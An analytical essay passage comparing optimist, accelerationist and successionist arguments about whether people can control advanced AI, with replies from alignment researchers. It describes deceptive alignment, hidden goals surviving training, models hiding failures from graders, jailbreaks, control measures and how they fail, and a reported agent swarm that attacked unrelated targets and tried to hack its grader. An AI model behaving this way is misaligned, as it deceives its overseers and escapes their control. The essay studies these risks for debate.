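### Whether AI gets power only if people grant it

The normal-technology view challenges the separation between p and u more radically. Its founding text is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. They accept that AI's abilities will probably increase indefinitely.

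Narayanan and Kapoor describe the usual fear as the belief that growing capability leads to power, and power leads to loss of control. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and they deny that power and loss of control must follow from growing capability. They say people who fear superintelligence have given up on keeping capable systems from gaining power, and hope instead that alignment will stop an AI with unlimited power from using it against anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent capable systems from acquiring that much power.

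In the formula, this means splitting p into the chance that AI becomes capable enough and the chance that capable AI then gains power. Suppose someone puts the first at 95% and the second at 5%. Even if they accept the pessimist's numbers for everything else, their forecast of catastrophe is only 3.5%. Their low p looks like doubt about AI's power, but it partly reflects confidence in control, because they expect companies, regulators and professions to keep deciding what AI may do.

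Narayanan and Kapoor have two arguments for breaking the chain there. The first is that modern humans are far more powerful than their ancestors because of better tools and knowledge, with little change in their biology, and that AI is another such tool. They therefore compare AI with people who use AI, and see no useful sense in which AI alone would be more intelligent. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. This is a testable doubt about power. If AI outperforms well-equipped human teams at such tasks, overseeing it will be much harder.

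The second argument is that organisations don't hand important decisions to a system that hasn't proved itself on lesser ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible and it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, the owner would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor also think safety helps companies succeed. In self-driving cars, Waymo had a strong safety culture and did better than Cruise and Uber. Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and headed for closure, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

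Narayanan and Kapoor describe many ways to control AI besides alignment. Auditors can test a system before and during use. Circuit breakers can stop it automatically when it crosses a threshold, and engineers can give it only the access it needs or make its actions reversible. A simpler, more reliable AI can monitor a more capable one. They don't recommend that a human approve every action, because the human would either approve actions without checking them or lose out to a competitor who skipped the step.

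Growiec and Prettner would challenge that last concession. They argue that people have a constant incentive to hand decisions to AI, because it cuts costs and wins customers. A firm that would rather keep some decisions for itself may have to give them up when its rivals don't. As AI gets faster, human judgment becomes a bigger bottleneck, so in an economy that insists on it, anyone who hands decisions to AI anyway can make more and more money. The economy as a whole may therefore have no choice about granting AI power, even though each firm does.

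Narayanan and Kapoor reply that races to the bottom on safety are an old problem. Steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants all went through one, and regulation ended it by making companies bear the cost of accidents. Regulation has worked less well where the harm is hard to trace. They admit that social media companies also raced each other and that regulators were slow to act, because nobody could easily prove what a recommendation algorithm had done. They also leave out military AI, which is a large omission for anyone worried about the dominance doctrine, since Growiec and Prettner think the pressure to let AI decide may be strongest there.

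The paperclip robot is also a weak example because it fails its early tests by misbehaving openly. Carlsmith describes a system that would pass such tests and be given more responsibility, because it behaves well until an open bid for power is worth the risk of being caught, which may be long after deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on with the help of AI and by looking inside the system. They may be right, but their argument for not needing alignment then depends on how well researchers can detect deception, which is a question alignment researchers are trying to answer.

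Narayanan and Kapoor would probably decline to fill in the formula. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true chance was always either 0% or 100%, and further measurements settled which. Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophic misalignment is a similar risk, which research might show to be zero, whereas the risk of nuclear war reflects events that nobody can foresee. This is a fair warning against treating a p(doom) as a measurement. The formula is still useful here because it only requires knowing what people believe, and the 2% was a good description of what the astronomers believed at the time.

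### The "missing quadrant" and the replies

In May 2025 Kapoor debated Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, at an event organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a summary of the debate, identifies the link between capability and power as their main disagreement. Kapoor expected many jobs to become a matter of monitoring AI and checking its output. Lifland thought this phase would be brief because AI systems would soon be better than people at monitoring AI. If he is right, people who keep the authority to approve an AI's decisions will become less and less able to judge them. Both agreed that governments should demand more transparency about what models can do and build their capacity to respond.

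*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a harsher reply from 2026, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people, including the critic, would like it to be true. That may explain the essay's popularity, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

Kapoor and Narayanan have since given more weight to the technology. In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani announced a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research and plan to test for it regularly, although in their first trials expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. Kapoor and Narayanan had already allowed in their 2025 essay that such self-improvement was possible, but they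 expected automation to increase gradually and spent little time on the alternative.

In their new essay, Kapoor and colleagues sort responses to AI on two axes: how seriously people take the technology's potential, and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capable model and a changed society. Many heads of AI companies score high on the first and low on the second. They predict a century of progress in a few years, as if a superintelligence would remove every obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues find it surprising that some of the industry's strongest critics share this outlook and therefore see slowing the technology as the main way to stay safe. People in the opposite corner treat existing institutions as fixed and want the technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves with those who take both the technology and the obstacles seriously.

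On this map, the company heads are close to their fiercest critics, as Torres's accelerationists were to the longtermists. Both sides believe that a capable model transforms society by itself. Kapoor and colleagues think this belief is mistaken, and they would settle the disagreement by persuading both sides to drop it. Neither side would have to change its mind about alignment.

They also count alignment as only one of several defences and call resilience the most neglected. Secure infrastructure and screening of orders for dangerous biological material would help against both a misaligned AI and a person misusing an obedient one. In the formula, resilience lowers both a and b and can leave u unchanged. Someone could therefore become more optimistic because hospitals and power grids were better protected, without becoming more confident that people can control AI.

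The two essays are in some tension. The 2025 essay treats slow institutions as a large part of the reason to feel safe, since they kept AI away from important decisions until it had proved itself. The 2026 essay proposes reforming some of those institutions so that the benefits arrive sooner. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years, so the essay considers how testing could become faster. In *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (2026), the consultant Mark Neely welcomes the essay and applies the idea to companies. He thinks some approval chains and procurement rules exist for good reason, and that managers should redesign the ones that are mere habit. He concedes that organisations that do this quickly can break controls they later wish they had kept. If AI gets power only when people grant it, each approval step they remove grants it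 a little more, and they may not learn which steps mattered until they need them.

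## What techno-optimist and accelerationist manifestos say about control

The best-known manifestos in favour of AI all promise enormous benefits, but the writers have different reasons for not expecting a disaster. The investor Marc Andreessen, in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), assumes that people will control AI. Amodei and Altman, who run Anthropic and OpenAI, expect a good future if developers learn to make AI safe. Some accelerationists don't think people need to stay in control. Of these writers, only Amodei and Altman disagree with the pessimists mainly about how hard control will be.

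### Andreessen's toaster

Andreessen co-founded the browser company Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Rachel Shin (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, a Fortune article, that he told an interviewer he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" about AI had reached Washington. He describes AI as a computer program like any other, which people own and control.

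His argument that AI won't kill everyone takes only a few sentences. He calls the fear a category error, meaning a mistake about what kind of thing AI is. Animals fight to survive because billions of years of evolution prepared them for it. AI is mathematics and code, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. It therefore wants nothing, and it can't decide to kill anyone. Step by step, the reasoning seems to be this:

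1. AI is not alive, because it did not evolve to compete for survival.
2. Only living things have goals, so AI has none.
3. Something without goals can't set out to harm people, so AI won't.

Almost everyone agrees that today's AI isn't alive. The argument's first problem is step 2. Evolution explains why animals have goals, but that doesn't mean nothing else can produce them. Training also selects behaviour, by strengthening whatever led to success. A chess program isn't alive, but unlike a toaster, it works towards a goal, checkmate, and looks for another route if its opponent blocks one.

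The argument works only if "goal" changes its meaning halfway through. If a goal is a result that a system works towards, machines such as a chess program can have goals. One could reply that the program doesn't really *want* to win, which is true if wanting requires feeling something. But then step 3 fails, because a system can do harm without feeling anything if it keeps choosing actions that lead to a harmful result.

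Some harmful things have no goals in either sense. Many biologists don't count viruses as alive, and nobody thinks a virus wants anything.

Andreessen has a good reply to the films he mentions, in which a machine wakes up and turns on its makers. A trained model has no inborn fear of death and no reason to resent anyone. But pessimists argue that even without such feelings, a system with almost any task has a reason to keep running, because it can't finish the task if someone switches it off.

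Amodei answers a similar argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). It holds that AI, like a robot vacuum cleaner, will not start murdering people because such an impulse would have nowhere to come from. He replies that AI models have deceived, blackmailed and cheated even though companies try to train them to follow instructions. In his view, training a model is more like growing something than building it.

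The humanities scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, complains that its picture of AI keeps changing. Early on, Andreessen says every child will have a tutor with infinite patience and compassion, and "the machine version of infinite love". A few pages later, he says AI is only code and doesn't want anything. Even if he means the compassion figuratively, a tutor that helps a child through every stage of development has to keep working for the child's benefit for years, through situations no programmer foresaw. If a machine can do that without being alive, it can also work towards something harmful.

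Andreessen also compares people who fear extinction from AI to the two groups that supported the prohibition of alcohol in the United States: "Baptists", who sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining society, and "bootleggers", who made money from the ban. In his view, the bootleggers of AI are researchers whose salaries depend on the alarm and company heads who want regulation to protect them from competitors. He also likens the whole movement to an apocalypse cult. These may be fair comments about some people's motives, and Andreessen has a financial interest of his own as an AI investor, but motives have no bearing on whether AI is controllable.

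In his other, better reply, he asks what testable hypothesis the pessimists have, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that danger was near. These questions were hard to answer in 2023, because models could then do little on their own. Sceptics can ask the same questions about his own view. If AI has no goals, then no system should be able to pursue, against its owner's wishes, an aim that nobody gave it.

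### How much power Andreessen expects AI to have

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published four months after the essay, Andreessen (2023) predicts an "intelligence takeoff" that will expand human capabilities to unimagined heights. He calls AI a universal problem solver and wants to put intelligence and energy into a feedback loop that drives both to infinity, until physical goods are as cheap as pencils and the planet holds 50 billion people or more. In the earlier essay, he concluded that if machines replaced all existing human labour, prices would fall almost to zero. He also called AI "highly likely to be the control layer for everything in the world".

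Elsewhere he expects much less. He puts AI on a par with electricity and microchips, though "probably beyond those". In the interview that Shin reports, he granted that AI may be the most powerful technology ever invented, but said it is still a "technical development" that responds to prompts. In the manifesto he denies being a utopian and says that change only happens on the margin. He thinks job growth can continue forever because human wants have no limit and because of comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by leaving some work to others.

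These statements are consistent if the power belongs to people. Andreessen expects people with AI to become vastly more powerful, but he never describes an AI that acts for itself. In his account, generals still command with the help of AI advisers, and scientists still do science with AI collaborators. He writes that people will "always be the masters of technology, not mastered by technology".

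Andreessen accepts only half of the power premise. He expects AI to transform the world, but as a better tool for people to use. A pessimist expects systems that could run a company or a research programme without anyone's help, and asks whether people could stop them. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Andreessen compares AI with people who use AI, although he expects it to transform the world far sooner than they do. He and the pessimist therefore disagree about whether AI will be the kind of thing that could escape control, rather than about whether people could control a kind of AI they both expect.

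Andreessen also accepts the common criticism that machines end up making decisions for people. In the manifesto he calls this "undoubtedly true", but says the freedom that comes with material abundance more than makes up for it. He doesn't follow up on what this means for control. If AI runs everything and makes many of the decisions, people are in control only as long as they can still overrule it. Owning the AI doesn't guarantee that they can, just as a bank that owns its trading software may fail to stop it from losing the bank's money in an afternoon.

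He sees a different danger in alignment. He fears that a small, partisan elite will use it to decide what AI may say and think. In the June 2023 essay, he asks "Alignment with what?" and, if the answer is human values, whose values. He compares alignment to the content rules of social media companies. The elite could do this only if alignment worked, because it would need AI that reliably follows the values it chose. He is therefore worried about what people will do with AI they control, which is *b* in the four-part formula. He accepts one more danger of this kind, that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm.

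Andreessen also makes a moral case for speed in the manifesto, arguing that AI can prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and friendly fire, so any slowdown leads to deaths that he calls "a form of murder". Whether this argument works depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's eight billion. Suppose, very generously, that AI would prevent all of these deaths as soon as it was ready. A year's delay would then lead to 60 million deaths. But if developers used the year to make extinction less likely by more than 0.75 percentage points, the delay would save more lives in expectation than it lost, even counting only people alive today. A reduction of five points would save an expected 400 million lives.

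Andreessen thinks AI has no chance of killing everyone, so he sees delay as a loss that doesn't reduce any risk. Someone who shares all his hopes for medicine but doubts that people will stay in control could still want to wait. His case for speed depends on his assumption that people will stay in control, and his comparison of AI to a toaster doesn't establish that.

### A good future on one condition

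Amodei promises as much as Andreessen does, but only if the risks are addressed. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he writes that he focuses on the risks because they are "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future. More than a year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he described the earlier essay as a picture of a civilisation "where the risks had been addressed". Readers who took that essay as a forecast of what AI will do by default had missed this condition.

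He defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks on anything a person could do at a computer. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In early 2026, he thought it could be as little as one or two years away.

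Amodei identifies the risks by asking what a national security adviser should worry about if a country of 50 million such geniuses suddenly appeared somewhere in the world. The country might have hostile aims of its own. If it followed orders, terrorists could use its citizens to build weapons, or a dictator could use them to seize power. Even a peaceful country might put much of the world out of work, and the speed of change could destabilise societies in ways nobody had planned for.

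Amodei, one of the most prominent optimists, thinks his imagined "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. He says the key question is how likely it is to choose to. He thus accepts the pessimists' view of AI's power and sees the disagreement as being about what the systems will try to do.

He rejects the confident answers on both sides. The Roomba argument, he says, doesn't fit how models already behave. He also thinks that people who claim training will inevitably produce a drive for power mistake a loose conceptual argument for a proof, and that the real psychology of models is messier and less single-minded. But he accepts a more moderate form of the worry. Models develop strange behaviour for many reasons, and as they become more capable, some of it may be persistent, coherent and destructive. For example, a model might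 carry a moral idea to an extreme and decide that humanity deserves to die for how people treat animals. He considers this combination dangerous even if nobody can predict which of these things will go wrong. He concludes that "if we act decisively and carefully, the risks can be overcome", and that the odds are good.

Amodei became more cautious during 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he wanted limited laws requiring AI companies to be open about their models' risks, and said that anything much stronger should wait for stronger evidence of danger. By September, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow down. He said that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". He also cited an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents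 launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, on targets unrelated to their task, and tried to hack into the program that graded them.

The damage was small, but Amodei thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the entire internet. The incident is the sort of observation that Andreessen asked the pessimists for in 2023. It counts against the claim that a model has no aims beyond those its users give it, though it doesn't show that AI will try to kill anyone.

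Amodei also says he saw little point in slowing down in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little about alignment from studying them. He thinks researchers can learn so much from current models that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) is the most direct in making support for building AI conditional on being able to build it safely. Amodei argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He objects to people who treat that chance as fixed, like the odds in a dice roll. With the right choices, he believes, people can make the risks "very small". He opposes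 a pause because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build AI safely. On this last point he adds in brackets, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

The case against a pause depends on this belief about safety. If nobody can build AI that stays under control, a democracy gains little by building it before a dictatorship does, and the cures never arrive. Amodei has therefore named controllability as his crux. But his promise doesn't specify what evidence would change Anthropic's mind, and Anthropic would be judging a question on which its income depends.

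The company has given some sign that the condition affects what it does. According to a passage of the essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security before training its next generation of models. It did not yet meet that standard, so it delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei calls the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter there added that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' abilities to alignment and safety.

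Pessimists welcomed the delay but thought it far too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence, even with AI's help. The American lead over China is much shorter than the time he thinks they need, so he expects safety to require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. If China refused and was determined to race, he would resume, but as slowly as possible without losing.

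The disagreement between Amodei and Lifland fits the control explanation very well. Both think superintelligence may be close, that it could overpower humanity, and that the outcome depends on whether researchers solve alignment first. Neither would let China win a race. They disagree mostly about how hard alignment is. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would help enormously, while Lifland thinks researchers need many more. If Lifland came to share Amodei's estimate, he would have much less reason to demand an immediate pause.

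Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Mowshowitz calls this the "operational excellence theory of alignment". Amodei is right that the risk depends on people's choices, but good choices help only if there is a method to choose. A careful surgeon does better than a careless one at an operation that surgeons know how to perform, but if nobody knows how, the careful surgeon's patient may die too. Optimists and pessimists disagree about whether people already know how to align AI.

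### Altman's two-step plan

Altman (2025), in *The Gentle Singularity*, sets a similar condition but discusses it less. He says that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity is close to building digital superintelligence. AI already helps researchers build better AI, and he expects robots to build other robots and the factories that make their chips. Yet he thinks the 2030s may not be wildly different in the ways that matter most, and that people will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes.

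Altman states the condition in a short passage on "serious challenges". He suggests that the best path might be to solve the alignment problem first, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without letting any one person, company or country control too much of it. By solving alignment he means that developers can "robustly guarantee" that AI systems work towards what people collectively want over the long term. This is a very high standard, and it requires more certainty than Amodei asks for when he writes of making the risks very small.

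Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, points out that Altman doesn't suggest how anyone might complete the first step, even though the whole gentle future depends on it. Mowshowitz also sees a conflict between the two steps. Altman wants AI systems to serve what humanity collectively wants, but he also wants individual users to have a lot of freedom. A user may want something that most people don't, and somebody has to decide whose wishes the AI will follow.

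Altman's example of misaligned AI is a social media feed whose algorithm predicts people's short-term preferences well enough to keep them scrolling, but works against what they want in the long run. Lifland replied that the example gives the wrong impression. He worries less about AI that serves short-term goals than about superintelligence that nobody can align with any goal at all. A social media company has decent control over its algorithm and uses it for its own benefit, so the feed illustrates a conflict between a company and its users. Even the company would be unable to control a superintelligence that resisted correction. Jeffrey Ladish, another participant in the exchange, thought Altman had chosen the right goal but was wildly optimistic about achieving it.

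Altman also relies on people's ability to adapt. He expects humans and machines to merge slowly and the change to feel "impressive but manageable". Mowshowitz answers with the history of chess. After computers began beating people, a person working with a computer could still beat a computer alone for a while, but eventually the person added nothing. If other kinds of work go the same way, people will be useful partners to AI only for a time, after which their say in what happens will depend on AI systems continuing to listen to them. Altman's second step therefore gives little protection if the first one fails.

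Altman and Amodei both argue in their essays that the future will be very good if people can align AI. Many pessimists would agree. Yudkowsky, for one, rejects only the expectation that people will align it in time.

### Trust in evolution

Verdon, the founder of e/acc, needs no such condition. In July 2022, under the name Beff Jezos, he and a co-author published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which bases the movement on physics. They start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter with an outside source of energy may rearrange itself to absorb more of that energy. From this they conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy.

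Verdon and his co-author derive the rest of their argument from this tendency. Living things reproduce because more of them consume more energy. Intelligence lets them find resources faster than evolution alone could. People form companies and states, which also compete for resources. Capitalism is therefore a kind of intelligence that steers energy to whatever helps civilisation grow. Verdon and his co-author want to accelerate this process towards its limit, which they call the technocapital singularity. They describe their aim as following the "will of the universe" and say e/acc is about having "faith" in adaptation.

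The physics supports less than this. The theorem behind the argument compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the total entropy that the process produces, and k is a constant of nature. Entropy is roughly a measure of how far energy has spread out. The formula implies that a process which produces a lot of entropy is very hard to undo, which is why eggs break but broken eggs don't reassemble. But it doesn't imply that such a process is more likely than a different one, so it doesn't by itself show that the universe favours intelligent civilisations over bare rock.

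Even if the tendency were real, it wouldn't give anyone a reason to help it along, because a physical tendency is not a value. The Sun turns far more free energy into entropy than all of humanity does, and nobody thinks this makes it more admirable. A reader made the same point in a comment under the *Notes*, with a story about a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wants her body to decay and feed younger organisms.

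It is also odd to campaign for an outcome that physics guarantees. The movement is unnecessary if the outcome will happen anyway, and if people could prevent it, supporters have to explain why they shouldn't. Verdon and his co-author's reason is that they value intelligence and consciousness and want them to spread to the stars. Many people share that moral view, and it doesn't depend on thermodynamics.

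Their more practical argument against control is that a government trying to steer a complex society works with a crude model and poor information, so its interventions misfire. They say it also suppresses the variety a society needs to adapt, and they cite a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher that the average fitness of a population rises faster when fitness varies more among its members. They conclude that people should leave new technologies to the free market.

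In Fisher's theorem, however, fitness means success at reproducing, which can harm others. If the bacteria in a patient vary a lot in their resistance to an antibiotic, they will adapt to it quickly, which is bad for the patient. A world with many varied AI systems might likewise adapt very fast, but selection would favor the systems best at spreading. Whether people benefit depends on whether serving them helps a system spread.

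The argument is also about steering a society, not a machine. Someone can agree that governments plan economies badly and still want every company to be able to switch off its own products. If control is as hopeless as Verdon and his co-author believe, that supports the pessimists' premise that people will lose control of AI development. Both groups expect this to happen, but only the pessimists expect the result to be terrible.

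Accelerationists expect competition between many AIs to keep any single one in check. Amodei doubts this, because companies train their systems in similar ways, often from a few base models, so the systems may fail together. Suppose each of a thousand AIs has a 10% chance of being misaligned. If the failures are independent, about 900 aligned systems would face about 100 misaligned ones. If all thousand are copies of one model, there is a 10% chance that all of them are misaligned. Even a small misaligned minority might do great damage with weapons that are easier to use than to defend against.

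Andreessen shows that one person can mix different attitudes to control. His manifesto celebrates variance and evolution, takes the term "techno-capital machine" from the philosopher Nick Land, and lists Verdon's online alias among its "patron saints". But he also insists that all the machines work for people, and he wants there to be billions more people. Verdon and his co-author have no such loyalty to biological life, so they could count an AI that peacefully replaced humanity as a success, while Andreessen would have to call it a failure.

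Marc Andreessen's manifesto still has an audience. On 1 January 2026, Andreessen Horowitz reissued a 2023 discussion of it, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*. At about that time, Amodei observed that AI's opportunities, not its risks, were driving many political decisions. Accelerationism also has a more cautious offshoot, the "defensive acceleration" of Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who wants to speed up protective technologies in particular.

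### Humanity's successors

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, makes the most direct case for succession, the replacement of humans by AI as the beings that determine the future. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession is inevitable because no single authority speaks for humanity or can decide how the world should run, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

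Yudkowsky could accept nearly all of this, but he and Sutton disagree about how to feel about it. Sutton told Patel that people can choose to see AI as their offspring and be proud of it, or see it as alien and be horrified, and he encourages them to take the more positive view.

Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, reportedly had a similar dispute with Elon Musk at a party in the 2010s. According to the physicist Max Tegmark, who was there, Page called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution and expected a good outcome if people let digital minds be free. Musk asked why he was so sure that such minds wouldn't destroy everything people care about. Page accused him of being a "speciesist", someone who treats a form of life as inferior merely because it isn't human. Page's position, as Tegmark describes it, combines the claim that a silicon mind can matter as much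 as a biological one with the claim that free digital minds will almost certainly turn out well.

Someone can accept that digital minds may matter and still doubt that they will turn out well. Carlsmith's example of a chess machine built to lose illustrates that greater intelligence doesn't bring better goals with it. A successor might be brilliant and care only about something that even Page would find worthless. It also might not be conscious. In the *Notes*, Verdon and his co-author dismiss this last worry, claiming that unconscious "zombie" intelligences will lose out to conscious ones in evolution, but they offer no evidence that consciousness gives a competitor any advantage. If unconscious systems compete just as well, acceleration could extinguish the consciousness they want to spread.

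Even people who welcome succession might change their minds over factual questions, such as whether AI will be conscious and whether its goals will be worth anything, but controllability isn't usually one of them. Suppose a pessimist and a supporter of succession agree that AI has a 90% chance of gaining overwhelming power and that people would then have a 95% chance of losing control. The pessimist thinks an existential catastrophe would be likely if people lost control (a = 0.9) and unlikely if they kept it (b = 0.05). The supporter sees a loss of control as the normal way for the next form of life to take over (a = 0.05), but fears that people who kept control would use it to hold civilisation back forever, which would also permanently destroy its prospects (b = 0.3). The pessimist therefore puts the chance of catastrophe at 77%, and the supporter puts it at 6%.

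Suppose researchers make a breakthrough in alignment, and both people lower their estimate of the chance of losing control from 95% to 5%. The pessimist's forecast of catastrophe falls to 8%, while the supporter's rises to 26% because people are now likely to stay in charge. The same evidence about controllability moves their forecasts in opposite directions because they disagree about which future would be the catastrophe.

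## Arguments that alignment is easy

Altman and Amodei say a good future depends on alignment, but they give little reason to expect it to work. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), the machine-learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that even superhuman AI will stay more controllable than people are. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, "a tail risk worth considering". Their low estimate doesn't depend on doubting that AI will be powerful, so they are the kind of optimists that the control explanation predicts.

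Belrose and Pope argue that parents, schools and governments have only crude ways of shaping a person, yet most people turn out fairly decent. Developers have much better ways of shaping an AI, so Belrose and Pope expect them to do better.

### Direct access to the weights

Their first argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Parents can influence a child's brain only from outside, by example, reward and punishment.
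2. Most children still grow up to share their culture's values and to treat others reasonably well.
3. Developers can read and change every weight in a neural network, and can calculate which changes will produce the behaviour they want.
4. Developers should therefore be able to align an AI more reliably than parents can raise a child.

The calculation in premise 3 is gradient descent, a very strong tool, and nobody can do anything like it to a brain. In a model with a billion weights, a gradient step typically moves the model about forty thousand times as far in the direction of improvement as a random change of the same size.

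Steven Byrnes, who studies how an AI built on the brain's principles might behave, accepts all this in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), but he distinguishes access from understanding. If a language model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, a researcher can look at every number that produced the answer and might still need decades to explain why it wasn't "banana". By contrast, if an aeroplane tends to pitch left in thin air, its designers can usually find out why quite soon. Byrnes thinks neither the access nor the difficulty of understanding is enough by itself to make anyone an optimist or a pessimist.

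Nate Soares of MIRI is more worried about what researchers will learn first. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023), he agrees that they could eventually work out what goes on inside these networks, and that this would help them with alignment. But he expects them to find inefficiencies and design flaws in the networks long before they learn how to give a network good goals, so the same research would make AI more capable first. For the research to help with alignment in time, people would have to stop improving AI just as improving it became easier.

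Pope replied under Soares's post that this misses the point, because gradient descent steers a network well even if the person using it has no idea how the network works. He is right about that, since training taught language models to write sonnets even though nobody could explain how they do it.

However, gradient descent improves whatever score the developers choose, so premise 3 holds only for behaviour they can score. They can't score what a model does in situations that never come up in training, and they will score work wrongly if they can't judge it. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, another reply, adds that nobody knows how to write down a target that would still be safe for a superintelligence to pursue. For a system too advanced for people to supervise, the argument therefore depends on good behaviour carrying over from work people can judge to work they can't.

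Premise 2 is also weaker than it looks. Byrnes thinks children become kind mostly because evolution gave them drives towards compassion and fitting in, and that parents deserve almost no credit for it. *Some quick thoughts* gives the example of raising an alien child whose deepest wish is to sort pebbles. Rewards might teach the child your language without making it any less keen on sorting pebbles.

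Belrose and Pope expect developers to take over evolution's role, because developers decide what training rewards. They add that human drives are simple. Byrnes replies that a simple solution is no help until someone finds it. He guesses that the drives behind compassion would fill hundreds of lines of pseudocode, and nobody knows what those lines are. Training from human feedback copies adults' preferences rather than these drives. He might agree that it copies them well, but then the comparison with how children acquire values doesn't support the argument.

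Belrose and Pope count jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules, as a way of controlling AI because the model does what the user wants. Alignment researcher Sam Marks points out in a comment on their essay that the developer wanted the model to refuse no matter what anyone typed, but failed to make it do so. Both descriptions are accurate, since in these cases the user controls the model and the developer doesn't.

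### Why training might remove a secret plot

Belrose and Pope also have an argument against the fear that an AI might plot against people while behaving well:

1. A secret plan to kill people needs circuitry that does nothing for the model's score.
2. Gradient descent changes each weight in whatever direction improves the score.
3. Training will therefore dismantle that circuitry and turn it into something useful.

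They write that gradient descent "will notice" the plot, but gradient descent only measures how a small change in each weight would affect the score. If a circuit stays inactive throughout training, changing it slightly has no effect on the score, so gradient descent doesn't change it. But many developers shrink every weight a little at each step, which would slowly erode such a circuit. The argument therefore has some force against an idle plot.

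A secret plan is harder for training to remove if it helps the model score well. Suppose an AI wants something unrelated to humanity and understands that it must score highly to get through training unchanged. The planning that serves its secret goal then also earns the high score. According to *Some quick thoughts*, gradient descent would improve the planning and leave the goal as it was. If training depends only on the score, it won't correct a goal that doesn't lower the score.

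Byrnes adds that a person can keep a secret desire for years, through millions of unrelated thoughts, without the brain's learning process erasing it. He suspects this is because the brain changes desires by a much cruder method than gradient descent, so the example applies mainly to AI that learns as brains do. Belrose replies that she sees no reason to expect the human reward system to overwrite every secret desire.

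Marks concedes more to Belrose and Pope. He agrees that gradient descent makes it hard for a model to sustain thinking that doesn't help it earn rewards, but he worries that the model could learn a wrong goal that earns rewards just as well as the right one. Suppose people press a thumbs-up button whenever a model's answer makes them happy. If the button and the happiness always go together in training, the model might come to care about either, and its score will be the same in both cases.

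If people can be fooled, a model with the wrong goal may even score higher than one with the right goal. For example, one model might complete 90 of 100 tasks and admit that it failed the rest, while another completes the same 90 and hides four of its failures so well that the graders approve them. The second model scores 94, and training favours it. Marks notes that deceiving graders raises a model's score only once the model is good at it, so deception could appear quite suddenly as models improve.

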